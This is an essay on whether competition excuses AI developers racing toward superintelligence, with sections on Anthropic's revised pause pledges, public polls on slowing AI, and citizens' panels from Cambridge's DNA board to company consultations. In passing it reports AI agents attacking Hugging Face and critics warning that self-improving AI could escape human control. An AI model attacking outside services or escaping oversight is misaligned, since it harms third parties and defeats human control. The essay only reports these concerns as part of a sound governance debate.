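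## Does competition excuse the developer?

A developer might accept that Kenyans, children and future people have not agreed to the risk, but reply that stopping would not protect them because its competitors would build superintelligence anyway, perhaps with less care. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given one of the fullest versions of this argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the idea behind the company was that a careful developer could make AI less dangerous overall than it would be if the company did not exist.

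### A careful developer at the front

The argument rests on three empirical premises and one moral premise:

1. If the careful developer stopped, others would still build superintelligence about as soon (empirical).
2. The careful developer takes more precautions than whoever would lead in its place (empirical).
3. With the careful developer at the front, the total risk of catastrophe is lower than it would be without it (empirical).
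4. A developer that lowers the total risk does not wrong the people it exposes (moral).
5. So the careful developer may go on building.

If the premises are true, the developer lowers the overall risk. A farmer who has never used a chatbot is then safer because the company exists, so he cannot complain that it is sacrificing him for other people's benefit. The developer is therefore claiming to have done nothing wrong, which is more than an excuse. Someone who offers an excuse admits a wrong and asks not to be blamed for it.

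The first premise is partly about timing. Others might eventually build superintelligence but take longer without a strong competitor, and Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". Suppose each year of safety research cuts the remaining danger by a tenth. A developer that brings superintelligence forward by three years must then be 27% safer (1 − 0.9³) than whoever would have led without it, just to leave the risk unchanged.

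It also matters who the competitors are. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and the rest will struggle to catch up. If so, a single American law could stop both leaders. Amodei answers that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, replies in a quote in Common Dreams that China also worries about existential risk and that it is too early to give up on an agreement.

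Every developer can believe the second premise about itself, but only one can be the most careful. Stelling and colleagues compared the companies' written safety frameworks, and Anthropic did score highest. Still, developers are poor judges of their own case. Häggström suspects that Amodei wants to press ahead more for glory than for money, and warns that high intelligence does not protect against motivated reasoning.

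In support of the third premise, Amodei says that a careful company changes how others behave, which he calls a "race to the top". When someone turns down other companies to join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell those companies why, and they usually become more interested in that practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. But bad examples can spread too, so a careful company that weakened its promises could make others less careful.

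### A lesser evil

One could defend the fourth premise with a lesser-evil justification, on which a person may impose a harm to prevent a worse one. A dam keeper, for example, may flood a farm if the dam will otherwise burst and drown a town. But she needs a sound estimate of the danger, and she may not flood the farm if she could lower the water with less harm.

The keeper can measure the water, but a developer has to estimate what would happen if it did not exist, which nobody can observe. The developer also has a large financial stake in the answer. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic's share sale in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Outsiders have good reason to want the company's estimate checked, although its financial stake does not make the estimate wrong.

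Besides leading the race or closing down, a developer could stay slightly behind the leaders, or wait before using each new model to build the next. Amodei himself notes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, though less powerfully. The argument is therefore a better case for having a careful developer than for having one that moves as fast as it can.

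The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, can take a job researching them. If he refuses, the laboratory will hire someone who would do the work with more zeal. Williams objected to the view that George should obviously accept, because it ignores the idea that each person is specially responsible for what he himself does. George could at least do some good in the job by working slowly, but a developer that has to keep its lead can't do that.

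### Three firms that each cite the other two

Suppose three firms together create a 12% risk of extinction, but any two of them alone would create a 13% risk, because each firm publishes safety methods that the others use. Each firm can truthfully say that, given what the other two are doing, it lowers the risk by one percentage point and so prevents 80 million expected deaths. Yet together they impose a 12% risk, or 960 million expected deaths, on people who would face no such risk if none of the firms built anything.

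No firm in this example has miscalculated, so the premises about risk can be true of each developer even when the developers together endanger everyone. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. If two men shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each can say that the victim would have died anyway. Parfit would hold both responsible, because the victim would have lived if neither had fired. By the same test, all three firms are responsible for the 12%.

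Real companies have come close to this example. In February, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. In September, Sam Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down but that he worried its competitors would not coordinate (Devor, *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*). Sharma and Monalisa write that each company can regard itself as responsible "while the race as a whole remains irresponsible".

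The firms are jointly responsible, but none of them has to stop by itself, because the risk would rise to 13% if only one of the three did. Unlike the dam keeper, who cannot negotiate with the water, each firm can negotiate with the other two. Each therefore has a duty to help bring about an agreement under which they all stop.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a further problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When any one member of a group can impose a risk on everybody, the most optimistic member decides for all of them. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

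Suppose five developers are each considering a launch that is too dangerous, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging the risk acceptable. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%.

Real developers read much of the same research and would often make the same mistakes, which brings these figures down. But competition also makes the problem worse, because once one company goes ahead, the other four can cite it as their reason for following, even though they judged the risk too high.

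Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a "principle of conformity", under which each member of the group relies less on its own judgement and acts more as the whole group would. The members could share and discuss their evidence. A developer could also distrust its own optimism, since its decision to go ahead would matter only if all the others had held back, which would suggest that it was the one making the mistake. Or they could all follow a majority vote. In the example with five developers, a vote would reduce the chance of wrongly going ahead from 41% to 0.9%, because at least three developers would have to make the same mistake.

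This rule does not imply that a company should copy its competitors. Most people who work on building superintelligence already thought it was worth the risk, so a vote among them would be biased. The rule was also meant for people who are trying to do good, whereas a company has to make money as well. The curse can also work in reverse. If any member of a group can block a project, the most pessimistic member decides whether it goes ahead, which is another problem with giving every government a veto.

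### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to stop training or releasing more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this promise with a list of measures the company plans to take whatever its competitors do, and a stricter list of recommendations for the whole industry. The policy justifies the change with a version of the argument from competition: if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

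Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with competitors. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but longer laboratory studies had not shown that it was high. The federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The old policy might have required some security measures that no single company could achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined its future standards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the policy's purpose.

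Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, note that the change came in the same week as a Pentagon ultimatum to Anthropic to relax its restrictions on military use. They found no clear link between the two.

The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without similar protection. They were against the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think a company that would not pause should say so, because otherwise it has a reason to understate how dangerous its models are.

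Critics reply that Anthropic had benefited from the impression that its commitment was stronger. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Evan Hubinger telling a sceptic that the conditions under which the company committed to pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Mowshowitz accepts that withdrawing a bad promise openly is better than breaking it later, but thinks the company should still face consequences, because people relied on the promise when deciding whether to support it. Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* objects that Anthropic could have kept setting an example even if it could not control its competitors.

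Mowshowitz seems right that a company can owe something for breaking a promise even if it had good reason to. A man who promises to watch a neighbour's children and then has to rush to hospital does nothing wrong by leaving, but he should ring the neighbour first. Anthropic did at least announce the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

Anthropic still makes two promises to delay its most capable models if necessary. One applies if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other applies if all the competitors that have one, or soon will, can argue strongly that they have contained the risk. Neither applies if several companies are close in capability and one of them is careless. By late May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

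### Calls to slow down together

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would support a pause if several leading developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms (Fortune, 2026). The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think this was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, seeking the kind of coordination that their companies said they lacked. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

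Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the phrase in September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now study models capable enough to misbehave in interesting ways. His plan had three steps:

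1. Independent evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first, because the others need partners. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the plan, but President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. The Chinese reaction is some evidence that an agreement would be hard to reach, though the plan also kept restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

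Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would benefit the leader. This is a good reason for someone else to set the pace, but it doesn't show that a slower pace would be a mistake.

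On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that the company was racing to be the first to build AI that improves itself, while warning that such AI might escape human control or put too much power in a few hands. They also accused it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving rules, and concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". The signatories included people who want to stop superintelligence and people who want faster progress. One of them, the physicist Max Tegmark, said that Anthropic boasted to investors about the same self-improvement it warned the public about, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026).

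*Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), an announcement from the Center for AI Safety, one of the groups behind the statement, describes the statement's target as the gap between the company's safety branding and its conduct. The evidence for a gap is fairly strong, since Anthropic's share prospectus presented AI that helps build better AI as a possible competitive advantage. But a company can race and still be safer than its competitors, and the statement does not address whether the world would be safer without Anthropic. Amodei admits to many mistakes but says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

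On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one, and would let regulators extend the wait. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a report in a Greek business newspaper, adds that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own and has postponed the first stage of training its next model until January. Anthropic's shares rose 5% that day. One day's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not think a delay of at least six weeks would be ruinous, so competition seems to leave a developer some room to slow down alone.

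Representative Greg Casar, co-author of the proposed ban on superintelligence, replied that slowing down is not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### What a developer still owes

A developer that defends itself by citing competition should tell the public how dangerous the whole race is, as well as how little it adds to the danger. Anthropic accepts this duty in its policy, which requires it to publish regular reports on its models' risks and to admit when a risk is significant in absolute terms, even if its own contribution looks small beside that of other companies' models. If that comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and an internal trust must approve the report. The report must also describe what the company has done to warn people and encourage regulation. But as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic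 still largely assesses itself, since its policy requires outside review of these reports only in narrow circumstances.

The developer should also support laws that bind everyone. If competition is all that prevents it from being more careful, a law that restrained every developer would remove the obstacle. Williams and Freund thought in the spring that Anthropic was doing less to promote such laws than its own reasoning required. Amodei's November proposals partly address their criticism, but the Center for AI Safety alleges that the company tried to weaken bills in California and New York. A company can oppose a badly written bill in good faith, but if it regularly resisted limits on all developers, it could no longer use the lack of such limits as an excuse.

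Finally, the developer should be ready to stop if its competitors do. Amodei has called a pause both "infeasible and undesirable", and competition can explain only why it is infeasible. He thinks a pause is undesirable partly because of AI's benefits and partly because he believes AI can be built safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A developer that would continue even if its competitors stopped is relying on the benefits to justify the risk, so it has to answer the people who do not want to accept that risk for those benefits.

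Promises to stop if others stop can also achieve nothing. If each of three firms waits for the other two, all three continue. They would have to stop at the same time and be able to check on one another, which is a good reason to want independent evaluators inside each company. Governments could set the date and punish anyone who broke the agreement. When CBS asked Amodei in September whether he would hand the technology over to the government, he favoured some kind of joint oversight by several democracies, but said this would be "the work of years". The newsletter Obsolete points out that he also thinks AI powerful enough to need such oversight could arrive as soon as next year.

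## Asking the public: polls, citizens' panels and company consultations

Several democracies might need years to set up joint oversight of AI, but a pollster can find out within days whether people want AI companies to carry on. Pollsters ran several such polls in September 2026, while Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slowdown were in the news. Cities and companies have also tried slower methods, in which ordinary people hear evidence or discuss one another's ideas before answering.

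### The polls of September 2026

Politico commissioned Public First to poll adults in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany. Respondents chose between pausing development because AI is already good enough and continuing it for the sake of significant benefits. According to *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), in the Greek newspaper To Pontiki, more than half in each country saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would "destroy humanity". On average, 12% thought this was almost certain.

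The other polls covered only Americans. CBS News commissioned YouGov to run the poll reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a joint poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Quinnipiac University ran its own poll and published the results in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling firm, asked about the Sanders–Casar bill, and Common Dreams reported the answers without naming a client.

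| Poll | Date and sample | What people were choosing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress | Published 9 September; over 1,300 likely voters | For or against a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September; over 2,000 adults in each of six countries | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for benefits | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |
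| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September; 2,051 adults | How fast to develop AI | Most would slow it down, very few would stop it completely |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September; adults nationwide | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

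In all five polls, more people wanted to slow or pause AI than to carry on as before. But Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the Politico poll, overstates this by saying that a majority wants a pause, since support passed 50% only in the United Kingdom.

The American parties differ less on AI than on many other subjects. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the Politico poll, 44% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 favored a pause and 40% favored continuing. Nearly half of these voters also thought the United States should not fall behind other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

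Americans don't have much confidence in the people now making these decisions. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Labow reports that 31% of adults approve of Trump's handling of AI and 39% trust neither party to do a good job. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, expects self-driving trucks to take his job. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said in the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

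### How the answers change with the question

CBS found that very few people want to stop AI completely, while 30% in the Quinnipiac poll chose to stop developing powerful systems only until someone could evaluate their safety. The two results are compatible, because someone who likes today's chatbots but fears more powerful ones could choose that option and still reject a complete stop.

An earlier poll measured how much depends on the alternatives. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a research group that studies public opinion on AI, questioned 1,007 likely voters. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports these results from three choices between two policies:

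| Choice | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% |

Support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was mandatory standards instead of no regulation. These answers are consistent, because most voters seem to prefer standards to a ban and a ban to no regulation. But a campaigner who published only the last row could claim that nearly two-thirds of voters want a ban.

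The 68% who supported the Sanders–Casar bill could accept or reject it, but they could not choose a milder law. The bill also combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so anyone who wanted only the pause had to accept or reject both.

People also answer differently depending on which kind of AI they are asked about. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against racing to build superintelligence, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever, and only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). But when researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked about AI in general, 49.5% disagreed that creating it would be wrong whatever the benefits, and 35.6% agreed that not creating it would be irresponsible.

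Poll results differ even on who should decide. Alex Bores, who lost a race for Congress after the AI industry campaigned against him, founded an organisation that commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that voters from both parties thought the American public, rather than billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide AI's future. That choice was rather easy, and when the Future of Life Institute offered a wider range of decision-makers, international scientific organisations came first, with national government agencies close behind.

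Voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not necessarily make it a political priority. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Over nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, did not put AI in their top two.

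People who fear AI but vote on other issues probably do care about the risk. A voter may expect AI to kill everyone and still vote on the price of food because she has to buy food this week and doubts her vote can affect AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that threats to jobs and children moved them most and the danger of extinction moved them least.

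How highly people rank AI as an issue also depends on how pollsters ask. AI came last of 13 issues in the poll for Bores's group. But in a June survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Nigeria, India and Brazil, just over a third put AI among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media (2026). Differences between countries may explain some of the gap, but people are also more likely to mention AI when they can name several concerns than when they can name only two, like the voters polled by The Argument.

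### How much risk would people accept?

No published poll seems to have asked people what probability of catastrophe they would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. Researchers usually ask instead how likely people think a catastrophe is. The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), for example, has a slider from 0% to 100% for the chance of extinction within a decade or two. It then offers four policies, from speeding up AI to pausing it indefinitely.

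These answers cannot show how much risk people would accept, which Scott Aaronson called their "Faust parameter". A dying man who puts the chance of AI causing extinction at 20% might still want to develop it, while someone who puts it at 1% might want to stop.

Economists have calculated an acceptable level of risk without asking the public. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) works out the highest probability of extinction that a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster economic growth. Like Nick Bostrom's life-expectancy model, it shows what follows from assumptions about what people value, but it isn't evidence that people hold those values.

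A website called *Should we build ASI* comes closer by inviting visitors to vote on building a superintelligence with a 90% chance of utopia and a 10% chance of killing everyone. But its visitors are self-selected, and a no vote doesn't show whether the voter would accept a 1% risk or no risk at all.

A pollster could divide a proper sample into groups and ask each about a different risk, such as one in 10, one in 1,000 or one in a million. This would be a cheap way to test Häggström's guess that an average person would refuse even 1%. It could also show whether people were using the numbers. If support were the same at one in 1,000 as at one in a million, people were probably ignoring them.

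### Why a poll is not permission

An exit poll can predict an election almost perfectly, but the winner takes office because of the votes. Similarly, a poll on AI risk would give no company the right to launch anything, even if it exactly matched the result of a future referendum.

People who answer a poll know they are not making a decision. A man who tells a pollster he would accept a risky operation can still refuse when a surgeon hands him the consent form. Nobody authorised the 2,140 people in the AP-NORC sample to speak for other Americans, who had no chance to argue with them, propose another option or vote against them.

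This also applies to answers that developers dislike. The poll in which 51% of British adults favoured a pause did not oblige anyone to pause. An elected parliament could create that obligation, and the poll gives its members a reason to consider it.

But polls can be evidence against a claim of hypothetical consent. A developer that says people would agree to its plans if asked is making a prediction, and the September polls suggest that many would not. People might agree if they knew more, but learning more about AI risk can also make people more worried.

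### One evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Soares co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he summarised its argument in about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed it with him and raised objections for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

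*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares an audience's anonymous answers to the same questions before and after the event. Audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers could be matched, the typical estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 people did not change their answer, while 29 moved up and six moved down.

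Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate afterwards and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Two people are far too few to show that expertise protects against a persuasive speaker, but the difference between newcomers and people who knew the subject well was clearer across the whole group.

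These figures are almost no guide to public opinion. People who choose to spend an evening hearing that AI will kill everyone are unusual, and 93% of this group agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. Also, only about half the audience completed both surveys in a way that allowed their answers to be matched.

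Kestin and Soares also recognise that people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. They had no comparison group of people who did not attend, and they did not ask again a month later. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. Still, the study makes it plausible that an hour of argument can change a newcomer's opinion, which is a reason to care who chooses the speakers and to let people hear more than one before they decide anything.

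### Scientists at Asilomar, residents in Cambridge

Fifty years earlier, a city in Massachusetts gave a group of residents several months to decide about recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms and growing it inside bacteria. Some biologists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the danger better.

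In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. A few lawyers spoke, and journalists attended. The scientists agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Some experiments would have to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do for the time being. The organisers kept germ warfare and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda.

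The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned these conclusions into detailed guidelines in June 1976. By then Harvard was planning a laboratory in Cambridge for experiments at the second-highest of four containment levels. Some of Harvard's own scientists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings at which researchers argued with one another before the city council.

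The council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments in the city and later extended the halt. The city manager appointed residents to a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. They included a nurse, a doctor, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil, and none worked on recombinant DNA. They met for more than 100 hours, visited laboratories and heard scientists on both sides. At one session the two sides argued their cases as if in court, with the residents as the jury.

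In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines and some further conditions. Laboratories would have to train their staff, check whether altered organisms were surviving or escaping, and include a member of the public on their safety committees. A city committee would supervise the laboratories. The council made the recommendations law in February. This was probably the first American city ordinance on recombinant DNA.

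Both groups concluded that most of the research could go ahead with precautions. But most people at Asilomar wanted to do this work themselves, whereas the Cambridge board represented people who might catch something from it. The residents could also have recommended a ban, and the city could have enforced one. They wrote in their report that the search for knowledge does not justify putting the public at risk unless informed citizens are willing to accept that risk.

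The board had weaknesses too. A city official picked its members, so they were not a random sample of residents. People in Boston and Somerville had no seat, although escaped bacteria could have spread to them. Many biologists later concluded that the early fears had been exaggerated, in which case the city had delayed useful research for about seven months for little gain in safety. That would be a small loss, and the rules did not drive the biotechnology industry away. Biogen opened laboratories in Cambridge in the early 1980s.

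A citizens' panel on AI could copy much of this procedure. Nurses and engineers could question Evan Hubinger and Yann LeCun as the Cambridge residents questioned biologists, and could decide how much risk to accept without settling every technical dispute. But the Cambridge council had power over both the laboratory and most of the people closest to it, while no council has power over both a frontier AI developer and everyone it exposes to risk.

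### What the AI companies have asked

AI companies have run consultations of their own. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults which rules a chatbot should follow, in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. The participants roughly matched the population in age, sex, income and region. They could propose rules on a website and vote on other people's proposals.

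Anthropic trained a research model on the rules that won broad support, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. It had not promised to use any of them in a product. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company removed duplicates, reworded the rules slightly, and later used one of them to train a model it released.

That same year, Meta held a community forum on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States read briefing material, talked in small groups online and asked experts questions. They then gave their views on how chatbots should advise people and how much chatbots should behave like humans. The results informed Meta's decisions but did not bind it.

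OpenAI consulted the public less directly, by giving ten teams $100,000 each to design and test ways for the public to help set rules for AI. The teams tried their methods on questions such as how an assistant should handle disputed political topics. Each team found its own participants, so no single group could claim to represent the public. OpenAI said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding.

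### From advice to a binding decision

Ovadya and colleagues propose six "Democracy Levels" for comparing such exercises. The levels measure how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process, which usually means a representative group of people who discuss a question before deciding it. Their own example is a set of rules on how AI may persuade people. Applied to the release of a new model, the levels would look like this:

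| Level | Who would decide on a release |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company decides alone. |
| L1 | A public panel advises the company, which can do as it likes with the advice. |
| L2 | The panel's decision takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance. |
| L3 | The panel's decision is binding. |
| L4 | A binding decision becomes compulsory whenever a certain condition is met, such as a model reaching a given level of ability. |
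| L5 | The public also controls which releases need a decision and how to make it. |

Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's forums at L1 and say Anthropic's exercise arguably belongs there too. They do not rate OpenAI's grants, but these cannot rank above L1 because OpenAI could ignore the results. Anthropic's exercise could have reached L2 if the company had decided beforehand on its criteria for accepting and rewording the rules.

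A high level does not guarantee that the public is in charge. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts, makes binding decisions about whether individual posts stay up, which puts those decisions at L4. But Meta did not design the board to represent its users. The levels therefore have to be used alongside other tests, such as whether participants are representative, well informed and able to discuss the question properly.

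The Cambridge board would also be only at L1, because the city council could have rejected its advice. It still had more power over the danger than any of the companies' participants, because it could recommend against the research. None of the AI companies asked participants whether it should build more capable models, how much risk it could impose or when it should stop. A participant who objected to Anthropic training its next model could propose that its chatbot be more honest, but that would not have addressed her objection.

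The Cambridge residents knew little about recombinant DNA when they began. Their example counts against an objection the companies could raise, that people can judge a chatbot's manners from experience but hardly anyone knows enough to judge a future model. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for handing over a decision is stronger when it affects outsiders, when they cannot easily opt out and when the effects are large. A decision to risk a catastrophe meets all three conditions. Ovadya and colleagues also list the safety standards for releasing more capable models as a plausible subject for a democratic process.

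They also argue that companies should not leave everything to governments, because companies have more of the relevant information and can act faster. This is a good reason for a developer to start consulting people before a law requires it. But a developer that writes the question can leave out answers it doesn't want, and at L1 it can ignore the answers it gets. Even a binding vote at one company would not bind its competitors, and a panel of 1,000 Americans would have no more right than Congress to accept the risk on behalf of a farmer in Kenya.
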